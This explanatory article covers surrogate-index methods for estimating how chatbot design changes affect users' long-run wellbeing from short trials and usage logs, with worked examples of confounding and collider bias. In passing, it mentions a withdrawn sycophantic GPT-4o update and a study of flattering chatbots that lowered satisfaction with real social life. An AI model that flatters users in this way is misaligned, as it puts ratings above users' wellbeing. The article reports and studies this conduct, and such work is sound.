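# Estimating the long-run effects of chatbot design on user wellbeing from short trials and usage logs

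## What problem is a surrogate index meant to solve for chatbot designers?

A surrogate index is a statistical tool for estimating the long-run effect of a change from a short trial. Some online platforms use it to forecast business outcomes, such as how many people will still be visiting in six months. In principle, it could also forecast whether a change to a chatbot will leave its users better or worse off.

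Suppose a firm whose chatbot has several million users designs a warmer version that asks about people's day, sympathises more readily and jokes a little. For two weeks, the firm gives this version to a random half of a sample of its users, while the other half keep the old one. People with the warmer version send more messages and give more thumbs-up ratings. The firm must now decide whether to give the warmer version to everyone permanently.

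The number that ought to settle the matter lies six months off. Write Y(1) for a user's wellbeing six months from now if that user gets the warmer version and keeps it, and Y(0) for the same user's wellbeing if the old version stays. Nobody can observe both, since each person lives through only one of the two futures. The average across all users is still a definite quantity:

average long-run effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

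Here E means the average over everyone who uses the chatbot. If wellbeing is scored from 0 to 100 and the result is −3, switching everyone to the new version would leave users three points worse off, on average, than keeping them on the old one. The definition includes the words "and keeps it" because the firm is planning a permanent change. If it stopped the trial after two weeks, returned everyone to the old version and surveyed them at six months, it would learn only the effect of two weeks of exposure.

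### What a trial shows and what a log shows

The two-week comparison is a randomised trial, or in the language of software firms an A/B test. Chance alone decides who gets which version. The two groups therefore start out alike on average, in age and past use, which the firm has on file, and also in temperament, debts and the state of people's marriages, which it does not. With enough users, any sizeable difference that opens up afterwards must come from the version. If S is the number of messages a user sends during the fortnight, then

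E[S | warmer version] − E[S | old version] = E[S(1)] − E[S(0)]

The firm can compute the left side from its records. The right side is the causal effect, defined as it was for Y, and random assignment makes the two sides equal. The same equation would hold for Y if the firm kept the trial going for six months and then asked people how they were, but after two weeks it has no data on Y.

Even for S, the equation applies only to the people in the trial, and someone who opens the app once a month may never enter a two-week trial. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists this "activity bias" among the field's open problems. The paper came out of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and it is the best public account of how platforms handle long-run effects.

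Firms also hold observational logs, which are records of what people did without being assigned to a treatment. Logs can run for years, and a firm can join them to surveys. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, did this on a modest scale. It linked 4,076 answers to a pop-up survey to user accounts to compare what people said about ChatGPT with how they used it. A firm that surveyed users about their lives and had logs of their earlier use would have the long-run outcome that the short trial lacks.

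Usage logs lack random assignment, so comparisons between users can be confounded. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, making them correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose half the users are having a lonely year. They chat for 90 minutes a week and score 45 out of 100 for wellbeing six months later, while the other half chat for 30 minutes a week and score 65. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect on anyone's wellbeing. Heavy users will still score 20 points lower than light users, and an analyst who does not know who was lonely beforehand cannot tell whether the chatbot caused the difference.

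Sigerson and colleagues note that people with more free time use a platform more this week and are also more likely to be using it months later. Phang and colleagues found a small group of heavy users whose conversations grew more emotional over time, but could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives had caused the change. The platform did not collect users' gender or earlier experience with AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same difficulty in identifying causes as a reason for running an experiment on established users.

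Five letters keep the pieces apart:

- A is the design change. A = 1 for users who get the warmer version and A = 0 for the rest.
- S is a surrogate, meaning an outcome that the firm measures during the short trial and uses to predict the long-run one. Messages sent and thumbs-up ratings are examples.
- X is what the firm knows about a user before the trial: age, past use, answers to an earlier survey.
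- U is a hidden trait, such as a tendency to loneliness, which the data do not record and which affects both S and later wellbeing.
- Y is the user's wellbeing at six months.

The trial data include A, X and S. The log includes X and S, and also Y if someone surveyed the users later. Neither dataset includes U.

### What firms count already

Chatbot firms already collect most of the candidates for S. Engagement metrics measure how much people use the product, in messages, minutes or days they come back. Satisfaction metrics measure how much people say they like it, through thumbs-up buttons or a score after a conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains why the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that April, describes the last check before a launch as a small A/B test. In that test, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences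 between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

Academic trials use finer versions of the same thing. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had British adults talk to warmer or colder chatbots for four weeks and rate each conversation from 0 to 100 on three scales ("dislike" to "like", "boring" to "engaging", and "unhelpful" to "helpful"). All three ratings are judgements about the chatbot, so a user can give it full marks in a week when the rest of their life is going badly.

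### What "wellbeing" means

Researchers measure wellbeing by asking people, usually with short questionnaires that long predate chatbots. The broadest is the WHO-5, which the World Health Organization (WHO, 2024) now publishes as a free tool. People rate five statements about the last two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested", from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The scorer adds the answers and multiplies by four to get a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing and a reason to look further. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, puts the threshold for a clinically relevant change at 10 points. That threshold applies to one person's score. An average effect of two points across a million users might mean that every score changed by two points, or that a fifth changed by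 ten and the rest stayed the same.

None of the five statements is about other people, so chatbot studies usually add a loneliness scale. They commonly use an eight-item short form of the UCLA loneliness scale, with items such as "I feel left out" rated from 1 (never) to 4 (often). *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*, a study of Iranian students that used the short form, reports that it correlates at 0.91 with the original 20-item scale, so asking fewer questions loses little information.

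Two further questionnaires, the PHQ and GAD, screen for depression and anxiety. The shortest version has two questions on each. In *The dental anxiety scale (DAS)*, middle-aged adults answered all four, rating how often over the last two weeks they had been bothered by problems such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things" or "not being able to stop or control worrying". Answers run from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and a total of 3 or more on either pair marks someone as at risk.

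Scales of dependence on the chatbot are much newer and less well tested. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used two in a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. One measures emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. The other measures problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counts at least seven scales for problematic use, each supported by only a few studies. Fang and colleagues chose the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which has four response options according to Vasiliu but five according to Phang and colleagues.

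Definitions are just as unsettled. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found eight studies that never defined the term. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who called themselves dependent on AI disagreed, on average, with the items on existing dependence scales. Perhaps the scales describe something close to addiction and these people meant a milder reliance. Either way, the evidence doesn't justify a firm treating a low score as proof that users aren't dependent.

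### Why the measures come apart

These scales rise and fall together only loosely, so the firm can't pick just any of them. Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues gave their participants 23 items covering general wellbeing, depression and anxiety, loneliness and social connection. They found two underlying factors, one for emotional health and one for social health, with a correlation of 0.39. Two measures with that correlation share only about 15% of their variation, so plenty of people do well on one and badly on the other.

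Treatments can also change one measure without changing another. Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and some for a single day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation in the two-week group, but the study found no significant change in emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. Sometimes two measures of harm move in opposite directions. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people whose daily task was a personal conversation were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything, once the analysis held time spent constant. The quality of people's social lives can also change without the quantity changing. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that three weeks with a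 flattering chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their real-world interactions, relative to a neutral chatbot, without reducing the time they spent with others.

A user could accurately report both a better mood and less social contact, because a warm chatbot might make an evening more pleasant and also replace a phone call to a friend.

The firm has to define Y before it estimates anything, and studies of wellbeing have defined it quite differently. Phang and colleagues narrow emotional wellbeing to loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, averages six items on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. In that average, a one-point loss of belonging exactly cancels a one-point gain in life satisfaction. A firm may accept that, but it should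 choose the weights deliberately, before it sees results that favour one definition over another. In the running example, Y is the WHO-5 score at six months, and the firm estimates effects on loneliness and dependence separately.

### Why the trial stops after two weeks

Platforms rarely run a trial for six months, though that would be the obvious way to measure long-run effects. Sigerson and colleagues report that typical online experiments last from three days to three months, and that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 of them a year. A platform that runs 10,000 two-week experiments a year has about 380 running at any moment. If each took six months, it would have 5,000 running at once, all drawing on the same users. Long trials also take up engineers' time, and if the new version is better, half the participants go without it until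 the trial ends. At least seven platforms do run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, so long trials are possible when a platform gives them enough priority and resources. The workshop's participants still agreed unanimously that it would be infeasible to run typical experiments long enough to see the outcomes they care about.

Frequent updates make chatbots harder to study in long trials. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, a six-month trial would measure the effect of a version that had been replaced before the trial ended. Wellbeing also has to be measured with surveys, which users are reluctant to fill in, as Phang and colleagues point out. They add that, for ethical reasons, people should know about and opt in to any experiment that concerns their emotional wellbeing.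 Ordinary A/B tests on message counts usually run without this consent.

Sigerson and colleagues' main example is a platform that changes the algorithm that ranks its content, tracks clicks, likes and return visits for seven days, and wants to know the effect on daily active users six months later. They note that a similar problem may exist for chatbots when a firm tweaks the language model or its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model gets before each conversation). The chatbot firm's task is harder because its servers don't record WHO-5 scores, whereas a platform's servers automatically record who is active in month six. To forecast Y, the firm needs a second group of people who have used the chatbot and also answered the questionnaire six months later. An analyst can use this group's data to estimate how S and X relate to Y, then apply that relation to the two halves of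 the trial. The resulting prediction is called the surrogate index, and it is correct only under some strong assumptions about what connects the two sets of data.

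## How does a surrogate index turn a short trial into a long-run estimate?

A trial of a cancer drug may take ten years to show whether the drug prolongs life, so researchers often use an earlier outcome, such as whether tumours shrink, as a "surrogate endpoint". In the 1980s, the usual definitions required little more than a close correlation between the surrogate and the outcome that mattered. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter standard, now known as the Prentice criterion. Under this criterion, once researchers know a patient's surrogate outcome, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of how the patient will fare.

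One of Prentice's examples was breast cancer screening, with diagnoses of advanced cancer standing in for deaths. The criterion requires that women with an advanced cancer die at the same rate whether or not they attended screening, and that the same holds for women without one. The definition of "advanced" must therefore meet two requirements that tend to conflict. It must be broad enough to include nearly every cancer that kills, and narrow enough that screening makes no further difference to survival after the diagnosis.

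Whether a surrogate meets the criterion also depends on which treatments the trial compares. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of a drug that lowers cholesterol. Similarly, dependence on a chatbot might be a fair surrogate for long-run wellbeing in a trial that changes the chatbot's warmth, but useless in one that changes the accuracy of its medical answers. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogates, and pointed to a large prevention trial that had reduced people's blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease.

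Prentice asked only for a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) showed how to estimate the size of the effect, using a second data set to learn how surrogates relate to the long-run outcome. Earlier work treated this relation as known and did not state the assumption that it carries over from one group of people to another. The paper first appeared as a working paper in 2019, and the final version is in the 2026 volume of the *Review of Economic Studies*.

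### Two data sets and three assumptions

The trial provides A, S and X, and the observational data provide S, X and Y for other users. The observational data don't need to include A, and the firm may have collected them before the warmer version existed.

S must be the same measurement in both data sets. If the firm wants to use dependence at week four, the observational users must have answered the same dependence questionnaire at a comparable point, and then the WHO-5 about five months later. Message counts and a final wellbeing survey would not be enough.

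From the observational data, the firm estimates

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The surrogate index is the average six-month wellbeing of users with the same surrogate values and recorded characteristics. The firm can estimate it with an ordinary regression, a machine-learning model or, when there are only a few combinations of these, a table of averages.

Estimating the effect of the warmer version from the index requires three assumptions. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "among people with the same".

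- Randomisation: A ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) in the trial. Which version a user gets is unrelated to how that user would fare on either version. The firm guarantees this by assigning versions at random.
- Surrogacy: A ⊥ Y | S, X in the trial. Among users with the same surrogates and recorded characteristics, those with the warmer version would be doing no better or worse at six months than those with the old one. This is the Prentice criterion, with X added.
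- Comparability: G ⊥ Y | S, X, where G records whether a person belongs to the trial or to the observational data. A trial participant and an observational user with the same S and X have the same expected wellbeing at six months. The observational data must also contain people with every combination of S and X that occurs in the trial, or the firm would have nothing to predict from.

### From the index to the effect

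The firm wants to estimate E[Y(1)], the average wellbeing trial participants would have at six months if they all got the warmer version and kept it. In four steps, the firm can rewrite this unknown average as something it can calculate.

1. E[Y(1)] equals the average of Y in the treated arm, E[Y | A = 1], had the trial run for six months. This step relies on randomisation, because the treated arm is a random sample of everyone in the trial.
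2. That average equals the average, over the people in the treated arm, of E[Y | S, X, A = 1]. This is arithmetic. The mean of a group is the weighted mean of its subgroups.
3. Surrogacy allows the firm to drop A from the inner expectation. For given S and X, the version makes no difference, so E[Y | S, X, A = 1] equals E[Y | S, X] in the trial.
4. Comparability allows the firm to replace E[Y | S, X] in the trial, which it cannot see, with μ(S, X) from the observational data, which it can.

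The same steps apply to the control arm, with A = 0. Subtracting one result from the other gives

average long-run effect = E[μ(S, X) | A = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | A = 0]

In practice, the firm predicts six-month wellbeing for every trial participant from their surrogates and characteristics, averages the predictions in each arm and subtracts.

The firm can't test the assumptions with these two data sets. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions jointly have no testable implications when A and Y never appear in the same data. If surrogacy or comparability fails, the subtraction still gives the warmer version's causal effect on the predicted score, but the effect on wellbeing may be quite different.

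### A worked example

Suppose the firm extends its trial to four weeks and sorts users at week four into low, medium and high dependence on the chatbot. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic short, that it ignores users' recorded characteristics. The observational data give the average six-month WHO-5 score at each level, and the trial gives the share of users in each arm who are at each level.

| Dependence at week four | Mean WHO-5 at six months (observational data) | Share of control arm | Share of treated arm |
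|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 60% | 50% |
| Medium | 58 | 30% | 30% |
| High | 50 | 10% | 20% |

The predicted mean for the control arm is

0.6 × 62 + 0.3 × 58 + 0.1 × 50 = 59.6

and for the treated arm it is

0.5 × 62 + 0.3 × 58 + 0.2 × 50 = 58.4

The estimated long-run effect of the warmer version is 58.4 − 59.6 = −1.2 points. The whole effect arises because, on balance, a tenth of users end up in the high group instead of the low group, where the average score is 12 points higher. The trial can't show which users moved, but the estimate is the same whether a tenth went straight from low to high or a tenth went from low to medium and another tenth from medium to high.

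Because users were randomly assigned to a version, we can trust that the warmer one caused more people to become highly dependent. Randomisation doesn't tell us whether dependence caused the differences between the three averages of 62, 58 and 50, since these come from comparing users who also differ in many other ways. The firm is assuming that a person's wellbeing would change by the same amounts if their dependence changed.

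A failure of comparability doesn't bias the estimated effect if it causes the same error at every level of S. Suppose trial participants would score five points lower than the observational users at every level of dependence. Both predicted means would then be five points too high, and the difference would still be −1.2. But if only the highly dependent participants would score lower, at 46 instead of 50, the true effect would be 0.1 × (46 − 62) = −1.6. As Athey and colleagues point out, a failure of comparability also does little damage when the treatment barely changes S, because the errors in the two arms' predicted means are then nearly equal.

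The firm could reach the same answer by reweighting the observational users instead of predicting scores for the trial participants. Suppose 40% of the observational users have low dependence, 40% medium and 20% high. To make them resemble the control arm, the firm counts each low-dependence user 1.5 times, each medium user 0.75 times and each high user 0.5 times. The weighted average of their actual WHO-5 scores is then 59.6. To make them resemble the treated arm, the firm uses weights of 1.25, 0.75 and 1, and the average is 58.4.

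With many surrogates, such a table is impossible, so analysts calculate the weights from models. One model estimates the probability that a trial participant with given S and X is in the treated arm, which Athey and colleagues call the surrogate score. In the example, with equal arms, this is two-thirds for highly dependent users. Another model estimates the probability that a person with given S and X belongs to the trial rather than the observational data. Weighting and outcome modelling rest on the same assumptions, but their estimates can differ a little when the models are imperfect. A third estimator combines the two approaches and remains correct if either the outcome models or the probability models are right. All three estimators can still be wrong if surrogacy fails.

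### A test on job training

To test the method, researchers need a case where they already know the long-run effect. Athey and colleagues used Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find jobs. In a trial in Riverside, researchers assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for 36 quarters (nine years). The programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

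Athey and colleagues then treated Riverside as the short trial, as if its long-run outcomes were unknown. Their observational sample was 13,725 people from trials of the programme in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored who had received the programme. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

| Surrogates cover | Effect if the early effect simply continued | Surrogate index estimate |
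|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Nine-year trial result | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |

With six quarters of data, the index estimated the true effect to within 0.3 points, seven and a half years early. Assuming that the early effect would last gave nearly double the true figure, because the programme's effect faded. The index could allow for fading because some people in the other three places who found work early did not keep it. The result for earnings was similar. Six quarters of surrogates gave an estimate of $239 a quarter, against a true effect of $249.

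With one quarter of data, the index was badly wrong because the first-quarter outcomes didn't capture most of the programme's effect. In the hidden long-run data, among Riverside participants with the same first-quarter record and characteristics, those in the programme still had employment rates 5.2 points higher than the control group over the nine years. With six quarters of data, the remaining gap was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

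The comparability assumption held less well. Even with six quarters of surrogates, employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than among similar people elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. The estimate was still accurate, probably because much of this gap was the same in both arms and cancelled out, as with the gloomier participants in the chatbot example.

Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of surrogates show only that the effect was between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Dropping comparability instead gives a range of −7.6 to +19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so even the conclusion that the programme helped people came largely from the assumptions, which happened to be close enough to the truth in this case.

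GAIN is also a rather favourable case, because the index used employment in the first six quarters to predict average employment over all 36, so a sixth of the outcome had already been observed. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, had a similar advantage when they used the method at the *Boston Globe*. They predicted subscribers' long-term revenue from six months of revenue and reading habits, then used the predictions to decide who should get a discount. The resulting policy performed about as well as one based on the revenue that later came in, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power. Predicting WHO-5 scores from messages and thumbs-up ratings would be much harder for a chatbot firm, because neither surrogate is an earlier measurement of wellbeing.

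### Why several surrogates can be better than one

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) explains that surrogacy combines two requirements. The treatment must affect the long-run outcome only through the surrogates, which is called full mediation, and no hidden trait can affect both the surrogates and the long-run outcome. Adding surrogates helps mainly with mediation.

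Suppose the warmer version also leads people to see their friends a little less, and this lowers wellbeing by one point at every level of dependence. Treated users would then average 61, 57 and 49 at the three levels, instead of 62, 58 and 50. Their overall mean would be 57.4, making the true effect −2.2 points, but an index based only on dependence would still give −1.2. Hung and Chen (2026) stress in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that two data sets of this kind can't reveal such a direct effect, because neither contains both A and Y.

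If the firm also measures time with friends at week four, S includes the missing route. The observational data show how wellbeing differs between equally dependent people who see their friends more or less often, so the index can include the loss. The firm might also add sleep, in case the warmer version keeps people up late chatting.

When surrogates move in different directions, the index can also weigh them against each other. In a linear regression, the predicted long-run effect is the sum of the treatment's effects on the surrogates, each multiplied by that surrogate's coefficient. Suppose each extra point on the week-four WHO-5 predicts 0.5 points more later wellbeing, and each extra point on a dependence scale predicts 2 points less. If the warmer version raises week-four WHO-5 by 1 point and dependence by 0.4 points, the predicted effect is 0.5 × 1 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.3 points. Without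 the index, product managers would have to decide whether the better mood outweighed the greater dependence, probably after seeing which answer favoured a launch.

A second surrogate can also help when a treatment improves a measure without improving what it usually indicates. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. People who click on an informative advertisement are often interested in the product, but clickbait gets clicks from people who aren't, so an index based on clicks alone would predict too many sales. Time spent on the shop's website would reveal some of the error. Similarly, a chatbot that ends every reply with a question might get more messages without making people more interested in talking to it.

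Using several measures of the same thing can also help. Athey and colleagues describe a training programme that raises skills, which researchers can observe only through a written and an oral exam. Each exam measures skill with some error, and using both reduces the bias without necessarily removing it. Scales for chatbot dependence are new, so they probably measure it with error too.

Longer lists of surrogates also have drawbacks, however. As the list grows, some combinations, such as very high dependence together with an excellent mood, may occur only among people with the new version. The observational data then contain no comparable people, and a model will still produce a prediction, but only by extrapolating. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop also found elaborate indices hard to use, because managers want to know why a score moved and lose trust when nobody can tell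 them.

Adding more surrogates to S also doesn't guarantee that the warmer version affects later wellbeing only through S. Users keep that version after week four, so it can keep affecting them in ways that no week-four measure captures. Even if S includes every route from the warmer version to later wellbeing, an unmeasured trait that influences both dependence and later wellbeing can bias the index.

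### Why good prediction is not enough

A firm can test its index by setting aside, say, a fifth of the observational users, predicting their six-month scores and comparing the predictions with their answers. This is a sensible check on μ(S, X), but a good result only shows that people with certain surrogate values tend to be happier later, not that changing someone's surrogates with a new chatbot would change their later wellbeing by the amount the index predicts.

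Fleming and DeMets (1996) warn in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that "A correlate does not a surrogate make". Their best-known example is irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, which are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of cardiac death. Three drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and more than 200,000 people a year in the United States came to take them. In a later trial of two of the drugs, 63 patients taking them died, compared with 26 taking a placebo. In a surrogate paradox like this one, a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

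*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) tests separately whether a surrogate predicts patients' outcomes and whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on those outcomes. It uses data from 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. The surrogate was a pathological complete response, meaning that no invasive cancer remained in the tissue removed by surgery after drug treatment. Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events of those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across trials, however, a drug's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. That estimate is very uncertain because there were only 12 trials, but even 25%, the top of its plausible range, would be poor for a surrogate.

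One explanation is that patients with milder disease are more likely both to respond completely and to stay well. A complete response would then predict staying well without causing it. The same could be true of a low dependence score if people with full lives rarely come to depend on a chatbot and also tend to be happy six months later.

A short-term measure can predict the long-run outcome perfectly within each arm of a trial and still give the wrong treatment effect. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows this with two straight lines, one for each arm. Suppose that under the old version of a chatbot, a user's six-month wellbeing is exactly 20 times their week-four mood on a scale from 0 to 5. Average mood is 3, so average wellbeing is 60. Under a warmer version, people report a better mood while chatting, but it carries over less to the rest of their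 lives, and wellbeing is exactly 15 times mood. Average mood rises to 3.6, but average wellbeing falls to 54. An index learned from users of the old version would predict 20 × 3.6 = 72, a gain of 12 points, when the true effect is a loss of 6. The prediction would be right if the two lines coincided, which is what the Prentice criterion requires.

An index can also predict individual outcomes badly and still estimate the effect correctly. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the three levels of dependence in the worked example account for only about 3% of the variation between users in the control arm. Illness, money and family explain far more. But if the warmer version affects wellbeing only through dependence, and both surrogacy and comparability hold, the estimate of −1.2 is still correct, because randomisation balances those other influences across the arms.

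Weak prediction also makes the estimate look very precise, because predicted scores vary much less than real ones. With 10,000 users in each arm and very large observational data, the 95% confidence interval around −1.2 would run from about −1.3 to −1.1. A six-month trial of the same size with the same estimate would give an interval from about −1.8 to −0.6. Sigerson and colleagues warn that these narrow intervals don't account for any bias from confounding. In the job-training test, the index based on one quarter of data had an interval from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, but the true effect was 6.4.

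## Why do hidden user traits bias the estimate even when the trial is randomised?

Random assignment makes the two arms of a trial alike on average, but heavy and light chatters can still differ, because how much users chat during the trial depends partly on the version they got and partly on their own traits. Hung and Chen describe the same problem in job training, where differences in motivation or ability affect both how people in the same arm do at first and how much they earn later.

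The surrogate index has this problem too, because the firm learns how S relates to Y from people who chose how much to chat. If a hidden trait U affects both S and Y, the estimate can be wrong even when the version affects wellbeing only by changing how much people chat.

### Same amount of chatting, different people

In the earlier example, lonely users score 45 for wellbeing at six months, everyone else scores 65, and the chatbot has no effect on anybody's wellbeing. Suppose each arm of the trial has 100 lonely users and 100 others, and the warmer version gets an extra 20 people of each kind to chat heavily.

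| | Old version | Warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely users who chat heavily | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Other users who chat heavily | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Lonely share of heavy users | 75% | 67% |
| Lonely share of light users | 33% | 25% |
| Mean wellbeing of heavy users | 50.0 | 51.7 |
| Mean wellbeing of light users | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| Mean wellbeing of the whole arm | 55.0 | 55.0 |

The two arms have the same average wellbeing, as expected. But heavy users of the warmer version score 1.7 points higher than heavy users of the old one, and light users show the same gap. The warmer version turns some light users into heavy users. Half of these people are lonely, compared with three-quarters of those who would have chatted heavily anyway, so adding them makes the heavy group less lonely. Only a third of the light group they leave was lonely, so losing them makes that group less lonely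 too.

The surrogacy assumption therefore fails. Among users who chat equally, the version helps to predict later wellbeing even though it has no effect on it. An index learned from users of the old version would predict 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 58.3 = 53.3 for the treated arm and 55 for the control arm. It would therefore estimate a loss of 1.7 points when the true effect is zero.

Statisticians call S a "collider" because two arrows meet at it in A → S ← U → Y. The firm assigned A at random, so A and U are unrelated among all users, but they become related among users with the same S. Someone who chats for hours with a dull chatbot probably has a personal reason to, whereas someone who does so with an engaging one may not. Because U affects Y, A then predicts Y too. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, call this situation "exceedingly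 commonplace".

The same trait also breaks comparability, even if the firm draws the observational users from the same population as the trial. Athey and colleagues explain that this happens when the mix of treatments differs between the two data sets, as it usually does. The observational users all had the old version, so 75% of the heavy users among them are lonely, and heavy users score 50 on average. In the trial, where half the participants have the warmer version, 70% of heavy users are lonely and their average score is 51. Recruitment could widen the gap, for instance if lonely people are more willing to answer a wellbeing survey.

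This error in the index doesn't cancel out when the firm subtracts one arm from the other, because it affects only the treated arm.

### A linear model

In the table, the index found an effect where there was none. It can also get the direction of a real effect wrong. Suppose

S = 0.2A + U + noise

Y = 0.10S − 0.5U + noise

Here S is engagement, U is loneliness, and Y is wellbeing in standard deviations. U and the noise in S each have a variance of 1, and the noise terms are unrelated to each other and to everything else. The warmer version raises engagement by 0.2 units, and each unit of engagement raises wellbeing by 0.10, so the true effect on wellbeing is 0.2 × 0.10 = +0.02 standard deviations. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a gain of 0.4 points.

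The observational users all have the old version, so their engagement is simply U plus noise. It has a variance of 2, half of which comes from loneliness. Comparing two users whose engagement differs by one unit, we should therefore expect the heavier user to be half a unit lonelier, which lowers wellbeing by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slope of Y on S in these data is

0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15

and the index predicts an effect of 0.2 × (−0.15) = −0.03, or a loss of 0.6 points on the WHO-5. The firm would shelve a version that makes people slightly better off.

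Collider bias accounts for the missing 0.05. Among users with the same level of engagement, treated users are 0.1 units less lonely than controls, because the version causes some of their chatting. Their wellbeing is therefore 0.05 higher than the index predicts.

A bigger trial wouldn't help, since it would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

The firm could not discover the mistake by studying its data more carefully. If loneliness affected neither engagement nor wellbeing, and each unit of engagement lowered wellbeing by 0.15, suitable amounts of noise would produce exactly the same data. The firm would see the same slope among observational users and the same rise in engagement in the trial, but the estimate of −0.03 would be correct. To tell these two cases apart, the firm needs some other source of knowledge about who uses the chatbot and why.

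### When the bias favours a launch

Now reverse both signs in the second equation:

Y = −0.10S + 0.5U + noise

This time the hidden trait U is having a stable life. Perhaps people with steady jobs and full diaries use the chatbot more because they have more work to give it, and they also tend to be happy six months later. Each extra unit of engagement lowers later wellbeing by 0.10, but the influence of U adds 0.25 to the slope in the observational data, making it +0.15. The index therefore predicts an effect of +0.03 when the true effect is −0.02.

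If I had to choose, I would worry more about this case than the first, because the firm would see no sign of a problem in its figures.

Engagement rises, ratings probably rise with it, and predicted wellbeing rises too. Satisfaction metrics could mislead in the same direction. Some people give high marks on every scale, so ratings of the chatbot and ratings of people's own lives will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

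### The general formula

Write α for the effect of the version on the surrogate, β for the effect of the surrogate on wellbeing, and γ and δ for the effects of the hidden trait on the surrogate and on wellbeing:

S = αA + γU + noise

Y = βS + δU + noise

The true effect is αβ. The error in the index's estimate is

bias = α × γδ Var(U) / (γ² Var(U) + Var(noise in S))

In the first example this is 0.2 × (−0.5) / 2 = −0.05. Van Goffrier, Maystre and Gilligan-Lee (2023), in *Estimating long-term causal effects from short-term experiments and long-term observational data*, derive the bias for a broader model in which the trait can also influence who gets the treatment. Randomisation removes that influence and the resulting bias in the estimate of α, but the estimate of β is still biased.

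The formula gives zero if the trait affects only S or only Y. A rainy weekend that makes someone chat more but has no effect on them six months later only adds noise to S. The bias comes from traits that affect both short-term and long-term outcomes, which *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) calls persistent confounders. Even a weak one can give the estimate the wrong sign. In the first example, with the other numbers unchanged, this happens once loneliness accounts for just over 4% of the variation in engagement.

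The bias is also proportional to α. If there is only one surrogate and the rest of the formula is fixed, the index therefore gets the sign wrong either for every design change that affects wellbeing through that surrogate or for none. So a firm that tests hundreds of changes can't expect its mistakes to average out.

Sigerson and colleagues report that experts expect observational indices to be biased but still find them informative for launch decisions. Online platforms have some reason to worry less about this bias, because they mostly want to predict later use, and a trait such as free time raises use both now and later. If Y is later use and Y = 0.10S + 0.5U + noise, the index predicts an effect of +0.07 when the true effect is +0.02. The prediction is far too large but has the right sign. When Y is wellbeing, the trait may well push in the opposite direction from the surrogate's own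 effect, so the prediction could have the wrong sign.

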